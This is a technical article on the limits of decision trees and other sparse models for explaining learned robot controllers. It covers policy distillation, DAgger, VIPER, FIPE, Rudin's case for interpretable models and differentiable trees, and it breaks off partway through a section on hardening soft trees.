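# Limits of decision trees and other simple models for explaining complex robot behaviour

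## Robot policies, decision trees and what an explanation is for

Many robots now choose their movements with a neural network, a mathematical function with thousands to billions of adjustable numbers. Training tunes these numbers until the robot does its task well, but nobody can tell from them why the robot acts as it does. A decision tree is a far simpler model that reaches its output through a sequence of yes-or-no tests on its inputs, and a person can follow each step of a small one. Researchers therefore build trees that imitate or replace the network, and offer the tree as the explanation of what the robot does. This work is part of explainable artificial intelligence, the field that tries to make learned systems understandable to the people who build, check or use them.

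A four-legged robot trots across a yard, clips a kerb with a front foot and stumbles. Its engineer has a log of sensor readings and motor commands, and a colleague gives her a decision tree meant to explain the controller. She enters the readings from just before the stumble, follows the tree's tests, and finds that the front thigh moved to a certain angle because the command a fiftieth of a second earlier had been for nearly the same angle. This explanation may be accurate, but it is almost no help to her in understanding the stumble.

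In *Distilling Reinforcement Learning Policies for Interpretable Robot Locomotion*, Acero and Li (2024) trained networks to make a simulated Unitree A1, a commercial four-legged robot, walk, trot, pace and bound. They then fitted simpler models to the networks' commands, including boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many shallow trees to produce each command. The boosted trees matched the networks' commands with an R² between 0.95 and 0.99, where 1 is a perfect match, and kept the simulated robot upright without help from the network. For most joints and gaits, the input that mattered most to the boosted trees was a command from the previous time step, often to the same type of joint. Commands that change smoothly are easy to predict from earlier ones, so a model can copy the network very closely without explaining why the robot stumbles. The importance scores also describe only the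 copy, and the network may not depend on the same inputs.

To be a good explanation, the engineer's tree should give the same command as the network in the moments before a stumble, even though these are rare and the data used to build the tree may hardly cover them. It should test things that the network's choice actually depends on, and the engineer has to be able to read it. It may also need to use terms such as "kerb" rather than joint angles. Even a tree that meets all these conditions might not enable her to repair anything.

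### Policies, episodes and returns

A *policy* is the rule by which a robot chooses its next action from what it observes. The *state* describes the robot and its surroundings at one moment. For a robot that walks on flat ground, the state consists of the positions and velocities of all the robot's links, according to *Learning-based legged locomotion; state of the art and future perspectives* (2024). Sensors rarely capture the whole state. *XAI-N* (Roth, Liang and Manocha, 2021), a study of a wheeled robot that navigates among pedestrians, therefore distinguishes the real state from the observed one and gives the policy only the observed one.

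An *action* is the policy's output at one step. In *Minimizing Energy Consumption Leads to the Emergence of Gaits in Legged Robots* (2021), the policy takes in 30 numbers describing the current state and the 12 numbers of its previous action, and outputs a target position for each of the 12 joints. A simple feedback controller then converts the targets into torques. The policy is therefore a function from 42 numbers to 12, which the robot evaluates repeatedly.

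An *episode* is one run, from a starting state to an end such as a fall, a collision, arrival at the goal or a time limit. At each step $t$ the robot collects a reward $r_t$, a number that the designer has defined, for instance one point for every step upright. The *return* is the total over an episode of $T$ steps:

$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_t$$

A robot that earns one point a step and falls after 130 steps has a return of 130. Training often maximises the expected value of a discounted version,

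$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t r_t\right],$$

where $\pi$ is the policy and the discount factor $\gamma$ is usually a little below 1, so that later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and fifty steps a second, a reward two seconds away has a weight of $0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$. The training procedure, called reinforcement learning, lets the robot try actions and adjusts the policy towards those that bring more reward.

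Return measures how well a robot does its task, not how it does it. When Acero and Li let one of their boosted-tree copies control the simulated robot alone, it earned over 10% more reward at walking than the network it had copied. The copy therefore doesn't behave exactly as the network does, which is fine if the aim is a better walker but should concern an engineer who wants to know why the robot fell under the network's control.

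### The controllers that need explaining

Learned robot controllers in 2026 come mainly in two kinds, and they differ in size by a factor of several hundred or more.

The smaller kind of policy maps joint readings to joint commands. In their review *Advances, challenges, and opportunities for legged robots*, Frey, Mattamala and colleagues (2026) describe how such policies are usually built for walking robots. Engineers train the policy by reinforcement learning entirely in simulation. The network has fewer than 10 million parameters (adjustable numbers) and runs at roughly 50 to 200 steps a second. It receives joint positions, velocities and torques, readings of the body's rotation and acceleration, and sometimes a geometric map of the terrain, and it outputs target positions for the motors. Some policies are very small. *Around the World* (2026) presents one that runs at 50 steps a second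 on the microcontrollers of a 270-gram four-legged robot and covers walking upright, walking upside down and recovering after a throw. Although these policies are small, Frey and colleagues count verifying and certifying them as an open problem, with a wide gap between what the robots can do and what anyone can formally guarantee.

The larger kind is the vision-language-action model, which starts from a network trained on images and text and learns to turn camera pictures and a written instruction into movements. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes one with about 5 billion parameters. Its inputs are several camera images, the robot's joint configuration and a prompt, which can include an instruction such as "clean up the kitchen", a shorter subtask and a generated picture of how the scene should soon look. Its output is an action chunk, a short trajectory of future joint or gripper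 commands. The model card for Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026) describes the same interface, with text, images and joint readings as inputs and numerical robot actions as output. A related family, which *HuGe* (2026) calls world-action models, builds on networks that predict video instead of ones that describe pictures.

*HAF-VLA* (2026) notes that most of these large models still work at tabletops or on wheeled bases. But Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, announced a model that controls entire humanoids, with a separate reasoning model to plan the steps of longer tasks.

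A single robot may use both kinds of policy. *CLIFT* (Chen, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) uses a Unitree G1 humanoid on which a vision-language-action model sets target angles for the arms and hands and a walking velocity and heading for the legs, in chunks of 1.6 seconds. A second policy, trained by reinforcement learning, turns those targets into commands for every joint. If the robot stumbles, the vision-language-action model may have set a bad velocity, or the second policy may have responded badly. A tree that copies only the second policy takes the velocity as given, so it cannot reveal a fault in the model that set it.

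The two kinds also differ in how well their inputs suit a tree. *TRIPLETREE* (Bewley and Lawry, 2021), a method for modelling an agent from the outside, assumes that every input is a number with a plain meaning, such as a physical quantity. A joint angle fits this assumption, but the brightness of one pixel does not. Roth and colleagues point out that software can flatten or preprocess an image into a list of numbers. Flattening alone makes it possible to build a tree, but the tree's tests would still mean nothing to a reader.

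### A tree with three tests

The standard small example is a cart on a track with a pole hinged on top. At each step the controller pushes the cart left or right, and the pole must not fall. A push to the right brings the cart under a pole that leans right. Here is a decision tree for the job, written by hand as an illustration:

```
Does the pole lean more than 2° to the right?
  yes -> push right
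  no  -> Does it lean more than 2° to the left?
           yes -> push left
           no  -> Is it swinging to the right?
                    yes -> push right
                    no  -> push left
```

The four end points are *leaves*. Each leaf holds one action, which the robot takes for every input that reaches that leaf. The *depth* of the tree is the largest number of tests on any path from the top to a leaf, which is three here. If every test has two branches, a tree with $n$ tests has $n + 1$ leaves, and a tree of depth $d$ has at most $2^d$ leaves.

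All three tests are *axis-aligned*: each compares one input with a threshold. The leaves of such a tree divide the space of inputs into boxes, and the action is constant inside each box. An *oblique* test compares a weighted sum of inputs with a threshold. With the lean $\theta$ in degrees and the swing $\omega$ in degrees per second, both positive to the right, a single oblique test could do the work of the whole tree:

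$$\theta + 0.2\,\omega > 0 \;\Rightarrow\; \text{push right, otherwise push left.}$$

The two rules sometimes choose different actions. Suppose the pole leans 3° to the right but is already swinging back left at 60° per second. The tree stops at its first test and pushes right, which speeds up the swing. The oblique rule computes $3 + 0.2 \times (-60) = -9$ and pushes left, which slows it. The oblique rule is shorter and is the better controller here, but its reader has to weigh two quantities against each other, while the tree tests one at a time.

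A learned tree for this task can be pruned to nearly the same size. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, copied a network for the cart and pole into a tree, which grew far larger than the task required when they did not limit its size. They then pruned it by removing branches step by step and checking the return each time. The last step reduced it from eight leaves to six and kept its performance. This result does not generalise to every task. Their tree for a simulated two-legged walker was allowed up to 1,024 leaves, but it collected an average return of 1,815, against 3,917 for the network it copied.

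Decision trees have several relatives that are also *sparse models*, meaning that they use so few tests, terms or inputs that a person can read them whole. A linear rule multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. A rule list is a series of if-then rules in a fixed order, and the first rule whose condition holds decides the action. A short formula combines the inputs with operations such as products, powers and sines. A short program can add stored values, branches and loops. (A behaviour tree, despite the name, is something else: a structure that sequences a robot's skills and fallbacks.)

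Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, print a complete linear policy for a car in a valley that is too weak to drive straight up the hill and has to rock back and forth. From the position $p$ and the velocity $v$ it computes three scores, and the car takes the action with the highest:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{push left:}\quad & 0.969p - 30.830v + 0.575\\
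\text{no push:}\quad & -0.205p + 22.592v - 0.63\\
\text{push right:}\quad & -0.763p + 8.237v + 0.054
\end{aligned}$$

At $p = -0.5$ and $v = 0.02$, the scores are −0.53, −0.08 and 0.60, so the policy pushes the car right. If the velocity is −0.02 instead, the scores are 0.71, −0.98 and 0.27, so it pushes the car left. At this position, at least, the policy pushes the car in the direction it is already moving.

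A model's *simulatability* is how well a person can work through it by hand in this way. Kohler and colleagues distinguish two senses of it, the effort of deriving one action and the effort of reading the entire policy. These are nearly the same for a linear rule but can differ greatly for a tree, because each decision uses only one path from top to leaf. A tree with hundreds of leaves may still need only ten tests to reach any of them. An engineer who has to explain a single stumble can therefore work with a larger tree than an inspector who must approve the whole policy.

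### Three roles for a tree, and two purposes

A decision tree can relate to a robot in three different ways, and the same diagram can be used for any of them.

A decision tree can be a *surrogate*, which people read to understand the network while the network continues to control the robot. The tree is made by *distillation*, which means training it on the actions chosen by the network, called the *teacher*. Bewley and Lawry take this approach, but they see a weakness in most surrogates, which give only the next action. Such trees leave out how well the robot is doing and where it is likely to be next. That is a serious omission when explaining a stumble, which unfolds over many steps. Bewley and Lawry's own trees store an estimate of future reward at each leaf and the probability of moving from one leaf to another.

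A tree can also be the controller itself. Roth and colleagues trained a network, copied it into a tree with 213 inputs and 6 possible actions, and let the tree drive the robot. They did not train the tree directly because they judged this often too slow or too difficult in complex surroundings.

A tree can also give a local explanation, which applies to one situation and may not hold in others. In the balancing tree, a pole that leans 1° to the left and swings to the right gets a push to the right. The path through the tree gives the reason: the lean is within 2° either way and the swing is to the right. The path also gives a counterfactual, which is a change that would have altered the outcome. If the pole had been swinging left, the push would have gone left.

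The effect of an error in a decision tree depends on how the tree is used. If a surrogate tree differs from the policy it imitates, the engineer believes something false about the robot, but the robot's behaviour doesn't change. If the tree is the controller, it cannot misstate the robot's action because its output is that action, so its defects make the robot drive badly. A local explanation can be right about one stumble at a kerb and wrong about the next, a metre further on. Anyone given a tree should therefore first ask whether the tree or another policy controls the robot.

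The choice of tree also depends on which of two purposes the reader has for it. Explanatory debugging is a cycle in which the system explains itself, a person finds the fault in the explanation, and the correction changes the system. Appropriate trust is reliance that matches the robot's competence. A tree can serve one purpose without serving the other. For example, a large tree with one visibly wrong threshold may be what an engineer needs for debugging, but no help to someone deciding whether to walk beside the robot.

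## Copying a learned policy into a decision tree

An engineer can copy a policy into a decision tree without looking inside the network. She has to be able to give the network a situation and record the action it outputs, and she needs a robot or a simulator to produce the situations. The full procedure has six steps:

1. Let the teacher control the robot for some episodes, and record every state along the way.
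2. Label each state with the action that the teacher chooses there.
3. Fit a decision tree that predicts the action from the state.
4. Let the tree control the robot, and record the states that it reaches.
5. Ask the teacher what it would have done in each of those states, and add the answers to the data.
6. Fit a new tree to all the data collected so far. Repeat from step 4, and at the end keep the tree that did best in a separate test.

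Early trees often make the robot fall, so step 4 is much easier in a simulator.

The usual tool for fitting the tree is CART, a 1984 algorithm that grows a tree from the top down. It tries every input and every threshold and keeps the test that best separates the teacher's actions. A common measure of separation is the Gini impurity, $1 - \sum_a p_a^2$, where $p_a$ is the share of action $a$ among the states on one side of the test. Suppose the teacher pushed the cart right in 50 recorded states and left in 50, which gives an impurity of 0.5. A test on the pole's lean puts 45 right pushes and 5 left pushes on one side and the rest on the other, so the impurity on each side drops to $1 - 0.9^2 - 0.1^2 = 0.18$. A test on the cart's position puts 30 right pushes and 20 left pushes on one side and the rest on the other, which lowers the impurity only to 0.48. CART therefore puts the lean test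 at the top and repeats the search on each side until it reaches a limit on depth or number of leaves.

### Behaviour cloning and why its errors compound

An engineer who stops after step 3 has done behaviour cloning. The training data contain only states that the teacher reached. If the tree makes a mistake while controlling the robot, the robot may enter a state unlike any in the data, where the tree's next action is little better than a guess.

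Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the worst case. Let each step cost between 0 and 1, and let $C(\pi)$ be the expected total cost of an episode of $T$ steps under policy $\pi$. If the tree disagrees with the teacher in a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the states that the teacher visits, then

$$C(\text{tree}) \le C(\text{teacher}) + T^2\varepsilon.$$

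The factor $T^2$ arises because the tree can make its first mistake at any of $T$ steps, with a probability of about $\varepsilon$ each time, and that mistake can spoil up to $T$ further steps. At fifty steps a second, a 20-second walk has $T = 1000$. A tree that disagrees with the teacher once in a thousand steps has $\varepsilon = 0.001$, so $T^2\varepsilon = 1000$, which is the highest cost an episode can have. If mistakes did not affect later steps, the expected cost would be $T\varepsilon = 1$.

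Some problems do behave this way. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a model predicts each item of a sequence from the item before. During training the previous item is always correct, but in use it is the model's own prediction, so one error makes the following predictions wrong until a second error cancels it. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, Kääriäinen's formula gives 4.7 expected mistakes in 100 steps and 17.7 in 200, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the mistakes.

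More data of the same kind may not improve the copied policy. Ross and colleagues trained a linear controller to steer a kart in a racing game from a human's demonstrations. The cloned controller didn't improve as they added laps, because the laps were very similar and showed little about how to recover from a mistake. In *Super Mario Bros.*, where the teacher was a planning program, the clone often got stuck against obstacles. The planner always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so the data had no examples of Mario standing right beside one.

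These failures occur when the tree controls the robot. If the tree is only a surrogate, the teacher still determines which states the robot reaches, so the tree's error rate stays at $\varepsilon$. Behaviour cloning is therefore a defensible way to build a surrogate that explains routine walking, but not one that explains stumbles, because its data hardly cover them.

### DAgger

DAgger ("dataset aggregation") is the full six-step loop. Ross and colleagues used it to train a kart controller that, after 15 rounds of one lap each, never fell off the track. In the Mario game, they also tried letting the teacher make some of the decisions during data collection. This worked slightly better, possibly because Mario otherwise spent much of the early rounds stuck in one place, which filled the data with near-identical states.

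For DAgger they prove a bound that grows with $T$ instead of $T^2$:

$$C(\text{tree}) \le C(\text{teacher}) + uT\varepsilon_N + O(1).$$

Here $N$ is the number of rounds, and $\varepsilon_N$ is the average error of the best single model of the chosen kind on all states from those rounds. The quantity $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. The last term stays constant as episodes get longer.

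The linear growth can be shown by handing control from the teacher to the tree one step at a time. At first the teacher controls the whole episode, then the tree controls the first step, then the first two, and so on until it controls all $T$. Each extension changes the cost only if the tree disagrees with the teacher at the added step, and then by at most $u$. Because the error rate is now measured on states that the tree itself reaches, errors don't compound further, and the $T$ extensions add at most $uT\varepsilon$. If the teacher can always recover from a mistake at a cost of 10, the tree's cost on the 20-second walk with $\varepsilon_N = 0.001$ exceeds the teacher's by at most $10 \times 1000 \times 0.001 = 10$, plus the constant.

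This result depends on several assumptions:

- The training loss has to be bounded and strongly convex, which roughly means that it has a single lowest point and curves upwards everywhere around it. It must also be at least as large as the rate of disagreement.
- The number of rounds has to grow roughly in proportion to $uT$, with unlimited data in each round. With limited data the proof needs on the order of $u^2T^2$ rounds.
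- A single mistake must be recoverable. If one wrong step makes the robot fall and lose everything that follows, $u$ is about as large as $T$ and the bound is quadratic again.
- The bound applies to the best tree of all the rounds, which need not be the last.

Decision trees don't satisfy the first assumption, because moving a threshold changes the loss in jumps. The bound therefore gives reason to expect DAgger to work with trees but doesn't guarantee it. A small tree may also fit the wider range of states badly, which would make $\varepsilon_N$ large.

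*Imitation learning from neural networks with continuous action spaces using regression trees* (Cichocki, 2025), a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, shows how erratic DAgger can be with trees. Cichocki trained trees to copy a network that balances a pole on a cart, scoring one point per step up to a maximum of 10,000. One tree scored the full 10,000, but a tree from a few rounds later scored 597, despite having nearly the same structure and a similarly low training error. Cichocki's explanation is that the perfect tree never let the pole come close to falling, so the new data contained few of the states in which a mistake ends the episode. The fitting procedure weighted those rare states the same as all others.

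### VIPER

*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced VIPER, a version of DAgger that gives more weight to states where mistakes have serious consequences. VIPER was meant to produce trees small and simple enough for a computer to prove safety properties about them.

VIPER needs more from the teacher than its actions. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the return if the robot takes action $a$ in state $s$ and the teacher controls it from then on. Let $V(s)$ be the return if the teacher chooses the action in $s$ as well. The difference $V(s) - Q(s,a)$ is what it costs to take $a$ instead of the teacher's action. VIPER gives each state the weight

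$$w(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a),$$

which is the cost of the worst available action. Before each fit, it draws a new training set from the collected data, picking each state with a probability proportional to $w(s)$. CART then fits the tree to this new set as usual.

The following numbers are invented. A walking robot can take a normal step or a high step, and its data contain 1,000 states of two types:

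| State | Times recorded | $Q$, normal step | $Q$, high step | Weight | Times recorded × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat ground | 970 | 100 | 98 | 2 | 1,940 |
| Foot close to a kerb | 30 | 20 | 95 | 75 | 2,250 |

The teacher takes a normal step on flat ground and a high step at a kerb. A tree with one test for the kerb could copy both choices. But suppose the tree has reached its limit on tests, and one leaf has to cover both types of state. With the original data, the leaf becomes "normal step", because the teacher chooses that in 97% of the states. The robot then trips at every kerb. After VIPER's resampling, about 54% of the training states are kerb states (2,250 out of 4,190), so the leaf becomes "high step". The average loss per state falls from 2.25 to 1.94.

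VIPER produces the better controller in this example, but its "high step" leaf matches the teacher in only 3% of the states. Someone who read the leaf as an explanation would think the network always lifts the robot's feet high.

The weighting can also stop working. If the robot has a third action, sitting down, with a $Q$ of 5 in both types of state, the weights become 95 and 90, kerb states make up less than 3% of the new training set, and the leaf goes back to "normal step". The weight measures the loss from taking the worst possible action, even if the tree would never confuse that action with the right one.

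Bastani and colleagues prove a bound for Q-DAgger, the general method behind VIPER:

$$C(\text{tree}) \le C(\text{teacher}) + T\varepsilon_N + \tilde{O}(1).$$

Cost here is the return with its sign reversed, and $\tilde{O}(1)$ hides logarithmic factors. The factor $u$ is gone, but $\varepsilon_N$ now includes the weights, so the bound still accounts for how much reward mistakes lose. It weights each disagreement by the state where it occurs, while DAgger's bound treats every disagreement as the worst possible one. If a fall forfeits all later reward, DAgger's bound grows with $T^2$, whereas this one grows with $T$ as long as the model is accurate in the critical states. The proof again needs a convex loss. Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that trees don't have one and describe their tree-fitting step as a heuristic.

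They also construct a case in which high agreement with the teacher and high return require different policies. An agent starts in the middle of a corridor. The largest reward is behind a side exit near the left end, and a reward almost as large is at the right end. The teacher goes left and takes the exit. A policy that always goes left disagrees with the teacher in only one place, but it misses the exit and earns nothing. Always going right earns nearly as much as the teacher does, despite disagreeing with it almost everywhere. VIPER's value-based loss favours going right, which is sensible for a controller, but "always left" is a far more accurate description of the teacher.

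In their 2018 experiments, Bastani and colleagues copied a network that played the video game *Pong* perfectly. VIPER needed 769 nodes (tests and leaves together) to match the network's score, while DAgger needed 7,967. To score 20 out of 21, VIPER needed 127 nodes and DAgger needed 3,459. In another task, balancing a pole on a moving cart, a tree with one test and two leaves was enough. The *Pong* network took in images, but its tree tested seven numbers describing the ball and the paddle, so the tests couldn't be ones the network itself used. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees are also larger than they need to be for the performance they reach. This is unsurprising because CART chooses one test at a time and never revises it.

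When a teacher doesn't provide Q-values, Bastani and colleagues substitute the logarithm of the probability it gives each action. If the teacher gives two actions probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, the state's weight is $\ln 99 \approx 4.6$, and with 0.6 and 0.4 it is about 0.4. The weight measures how much more probable one action is than the other, which matches the expected return lost through a mistake only if training has tied the probabilities to expected return. Kohler and colleagues used Q-DAgger only with deep Q-networks, which learn Q-values during training. In their comparison, DAgger did better than behaviour cloning on classic control tasks and simulated robots, and Q-DAgger did better than DAgger on Atari games, where they tested only those two methods.

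### Soft trees and linear leaves

An engineer can also change the kind of tree. In a soft tree, a test doesn't send the input down one branch. It gives each branch a share, and the output is the average of all the leaves weighted by their shares. Suppose the test "does the pole lean more than 2° to the right?" gives the "yes" branch a share of

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2(\theta - 2)}},$$

where $\theta$ is the lean in degrees. At 2.5° the share is 0.73. If the "yes" leaf pushes with 10 newtons to the right and the "no" leaf with 10 to the left, the soft tree pushes right with $0.73 \times 10 - 0.27 \times 10 = 4.6$ newtons. An ordinary tree would push with the full 10.

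The output of a soft tree changes smoothly with its thresholds, so the methods that train neural networks can adjust all the tests together, which CART can't do. Smooth output also suits motors better than jumps between constant leaves. However, every leaf contributes to every action, so the reader no longer has a single path to follow. One remedy is to train a soft tree and then turn it into an ordinary one. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) reports that a method by Rodriguez and colleagues does this. The ordinary tree approximates the soft one, so anyone who uses it has to check it against the teacher again.

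A tree can also keep its ordinary tests but have a linear formula in each leaf instead of a fixed action. In pole balancing, for example, a single leaf can then push harder the further the pole leans, which would take many fixed-action leaves to imitate. Bastani and colleagues balanced a pole with a tree of one test and two linear leaves, trained to imitate a conventional controller computed from the equations of motion. This design suits teachers whose commands are close to linear within large regions, but the reader has to work through a weighted sum at the end of each path.

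The linear model U-tree copies the teacher's Q-values instead of its actions. It has one tree for each action, and each leaf holds a linear formula that predicts that action's Q-value. The robot takes the action with the highest prediction. Training adjusts a leaf's formula step by step and splits the leaf if the error stays too high. The reader can see how good each action is predicted to be, but has to follow two trees to compare two actions.

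Green and Sheppard, in *On the Performance and Robustness of Linear Model U-Trees in Mimic Learning*, tested this design on the cart and pole, where both of their teachers scored the maximum of 500. The copies scored between 15 and 75, and random pushes scored 21. The copy with the most accurate Q-values had a median error of 1.13 but the lowest score, so accurate Q-values are clearly not enough. A likely reason is that the teacher can correct one wrong push when the pole is well balanced, so the two actions have nearly equal Q-values and an error of 1 can easily reverse their order.

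The choice of teacher also mattered. Copies of the teacher that tolerated more noise scored 54 to 75, while copies of the other did no better than random play. Green and Sheppard suggest that the copies led the robot into states where the less robust teacher had never learned a good policy. DAgger has the same weakness, because step 5 relies on the teacher's action being worth copying in every state the tree reaches. A walking policy may not have learned a sensible action for a posture it never gets into by itself.

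Green and Sheppard recommend collecting fresh data before settling on a final tree, and using that data to remove any branch that predicts worse than the node above it. On the cart-and-pole task, this removed between about a quarter and half of the leaves. The effect on the score was mixed, so they advise testing the tree with and without those branches.

If one tree can't copy the teacher's policy well, an engineer can use several. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* describes MoET, an extension of VIPER that trains different trees for different regions of the state space. The paper also says that both methods do badly when a tree approximates the teacher's policy poorly.

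### Several continuous motor commands

The walking robots in the previous section have twelve joints, each with a target angle that can take any value in a range. Reducing each joint's command to just three levels would still leave $3^{12} = 531{,}441$ combined actions. A regression tree avoids this by storing numbers in its leaves. CART picks the tests that most reduce the squared error, and each leaf outputs the average of the teacher's commands for the states that reach it. But if the teacher steers 30° left around a post in some states and 30° right in others, a leaf that averages these commands can steer straight at the post.

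The engineer also has to decide how many trees to fit. A single tree with twelve numbers in every leaf gives the reader one set of tests for the whole body and shows which joint movements go together. But a test that separates the thigh commands well may not help predict the knee commands. Twelve separate trees can each be smaller, but the reader can't easily see from them how the joints coordinate. Errors in a joint that swings through 60° can be ten times as large as errors in one that moves through 6°, and a hundred times as large once squared. With a single tree, most of the tests will therefore be chosen to fit the joint with the larger swing unless the engineer rescales the commands.

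VIPER's weighting is difficult to use with continuous commands, because finding the lowest Q-value means searching infinitely many commands instead of comparing, for example, three actions. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists VIPER among the methods that work only with discrete actions. Bastani and colleagues did fit a regression tree for the half-cheetah, a simulated running robot. The tree earned a return of 4,014, compared with the network's 4,189, but it had 9,757 nodes, too many for anyone to read as a whole.

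Cichocki names the algorithm AggreVaTe as another possible remedy. It stops the current policy at a random moment, tries one exploratory action, lets the teacher finish the episode and records the resulting penalty. This directly measures how much a mistake worsens the outcome and doesn't require a search over all actions. Cichocki didn't test it on his trees.

### Adding fidelity to the training objective

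Liu, Chen and Tan (2023), in *Fidelity-Induced Interpretable Policy Extraction for Reinforcement Learning*, object that VIPER and similar methods optimize for return when their purpose is to explain the teacher. This is partly unfair to VIPER, whose training loss is zero wherever the tree agrees with the teacher. But the loss gives almost no weight to states where all actions have about the same value, so the tree can differ from the teacher there with almost no increase in the loss.

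Their method, FIPE, subtracts a penalty for disagreement from the return:

$$R = U - \eta\,\bigl(\pi(a \mid s) - \tilde{\pi}(a \mid s)\bigr)^2.$$

Here $U$ is the discounted return from the current step onwards, $\pi(a \mid s)$ and $\tilde{\pi}(a \mid s)$ are the probabilities that the teacher and the tree take action $a$, and $\eta$ is the weight on fidelity. If $\eta = 10$ and the teacher takes an action with probability 0.9, a tree that always takes that action loses 0.1 points, and a tree that never takes it loses 8.1.

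Liu and colleagues use the adjusted return to decide whether a newly fitted tree should replace the old one. They keep at most ten trees and rank them in short tests. The penalty therefore affects which trees are kept, but not how the fitting algorithm chooses splits within a tree.

They tested FIPE in the strategy game *StarCraft II*, on small battles that included one with three soldiers a side (3m) and one with eight (8m). Agreement is the share of decisions in which the tree chose the teacher's action:

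| Method | 3m: agreement | 3m: battles won | 8m: agreement | 8m: battles won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAgger | 71.7% | 77.2% | 76.7% | 22.8% |
| VIPER | 66.0% | 77.8% | 76.5% | 0.7% |
| FIPE | 89.3% | 87.7% | 79.1% | 24.0% |

In the smaller battle, VIPER's trees agreed with the teacher less often than DAgger's but won just as often, as expected from a method that prioritizes return. FIPE improved both agreement and win rate in this battle, but it barely raised agreement in the larger one. There, DAgger's and VIPER's trees agreed with the teacher almost equally often, but DAgger's won 22.8% of their battles and VIPER's won almost none.

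Liu and colleagues argue that the penalty does not reduce return in the long run, because with enough data the tree converges on the teacher and the penalty shrinks to zero. That can happen only if the tree can represent the teacher's policy. A tree small enough to read often can't, and the engineer then has to choose $\eta$ according to whether she wants a controller or an explanation.

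## Training a decision tree as the controller itself

When a decision tree controls the robot, its tests are the rule by which the robot acts, so an engineer doesn't have to choose between a good controller and an accurate explanation. The engineer can also train the tree directly on the task, without a teacher. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives the best-known argument for using readable models in this way when mistakes have serious consequences.

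### Rudin's argument, applied to robots

Rudin writes mainly about courts, hospitals and power grids, where a model predicts, for example, whether the police will arrest someone again after release. Her argument has four premises:

1. If a surrogate always agreed with the network, people could use the surrogate and wouldn't need the network.
2. If it sometimes disagrees, it misdescribes the network in those cases. People who can't tell which cases these are can't trust any of its explanations.
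3. Even where the two agree, the surrogate may rely on different inputs and so give a false reason for a correct prediction.
4. A readable model is often about as accurate as a network, so using it costs little.

She concludes that where the stakes are high, the readable model should make the decision.

The first premise holds for robots if the tree agrees with the network in every state that the robot reaches under the network's control. If the tree takes over from the same starting state, it chooses the same first action, the robot reaches the same next state, and so on to the end of the episode, so the tree could replace the network. But the tree explains the robot's behaviour only if someone can read it, and Bastani and colleagues needed 9,757 nodes for a tree that nearly matched their network on the half-cheetah.

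The second premise is weaker for robots than for courts. Rudin uses the example of a surrogate that agrees with the original model 90% of the time. On a robot that acts fifty times a second, such a surrogate would misdescribe about five commands every second. But the robot's engineer can find these errors by giving any logged state to both the tree and the network and comparing their actions, while a defendant can't query a company's proprietary model to find out whether the surrogate is wrong about his case.

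That comparison checks only the action, so it doesn't help with the third premise. Rudin's example is a model that predicts arrests from age and criminal history. Both are correlated with race in her data, so a surrogate with a rule about race could match the predictions well and still be wrong about how the model makes them. Acero and Li's boosted trees may likewise be wrong about how a walking robot's controller chooses its commands, since they predicted those commands largely from earlier ones. This doubt doesn't arise when the tree is the controller, because the tree's own rules choose the action.

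The fourth premise is the hardest to apply to robots. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, Rudin found that algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. She also reports that three rules about age and past crimes predict rearrest as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial risk score that uses more than 130 factors. She makes the claim mainly for structured data with meaningful inputs, and she allows that some applications may need a black box, although she hasn't found one. Joint angles are meaningful inputs, but Ringer and Tokic's tree for a two-legged walker earned less than half the network's return. One likely reason is that a robot's bad step changes every state that follows, whereas a prediction about one defendant doesn't affect the next case.

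Rudin might call the comparison unfair. She makes a similar objection to comparing CART, an algorithm from 1984, with a deep network from 2018 and concluding that readable models are less accurate. Trees trained directly on the task are a better test.

*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) advises people who make high-stakes decisions to aim for a readable model that is "as accurate as the black box". If a robot's tree meets that standard, the case for using it is strong. But if the tree makes the robot fall more often, the high stakes also count against it, because a fall can injure a bystander even when the controller is readable. The argument for using trees in robots therefore depends on how much performance a well-trained tree loses.

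### Differentiable trees and the cost of hardening them

*SPOT* (2025), which presents another method for training tree policies, calls the problem "notoriously difficult". Reinforcement learning usually makes small changes to a policy's parameters in the direction that raises the return. Moving a tree's threshold from 2° to 2.01° changes the action in hardly any states, so there is usually no direction to follow. Replacing the input a node tests with another changes many actions at once.

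Silva, Killian and colleagues (2019), in *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, deal with this by training a soft tree, the method credited in the previous section to Rodriguez, one of the co-authors. Each test compares a weighted sum of all the inputs with a threshold and splits the result between the two branches in proportions that change gradually with the sum. Training adjusts the weights, thresholds and leaves together.

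Silva and colleagues compared two ways of training on a chain of four states, where the correct threshold is 2.5. With Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, the updates stop at five different thresholds, only one of them correct. With policy gradients, which adjust the action probabilities directly, the updates stop only at 2.465 or, from the mirror-image starting state, at 2.535. They therefore recommend policy gradients for these trees.

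After training, they harden the tree. At each test they keep only the input with the largest weight, divide the threshold by that weight, and replace the gradual share with a yes-or-no answer. Each leaf keeps only its most probable action. For example, take a soft test on a pole's lean $\theta$ and swing $\omega$:

$$2\theta + 0.4\,\omega > 4 \quad\longrightarrow\quad \theta > 2.$$

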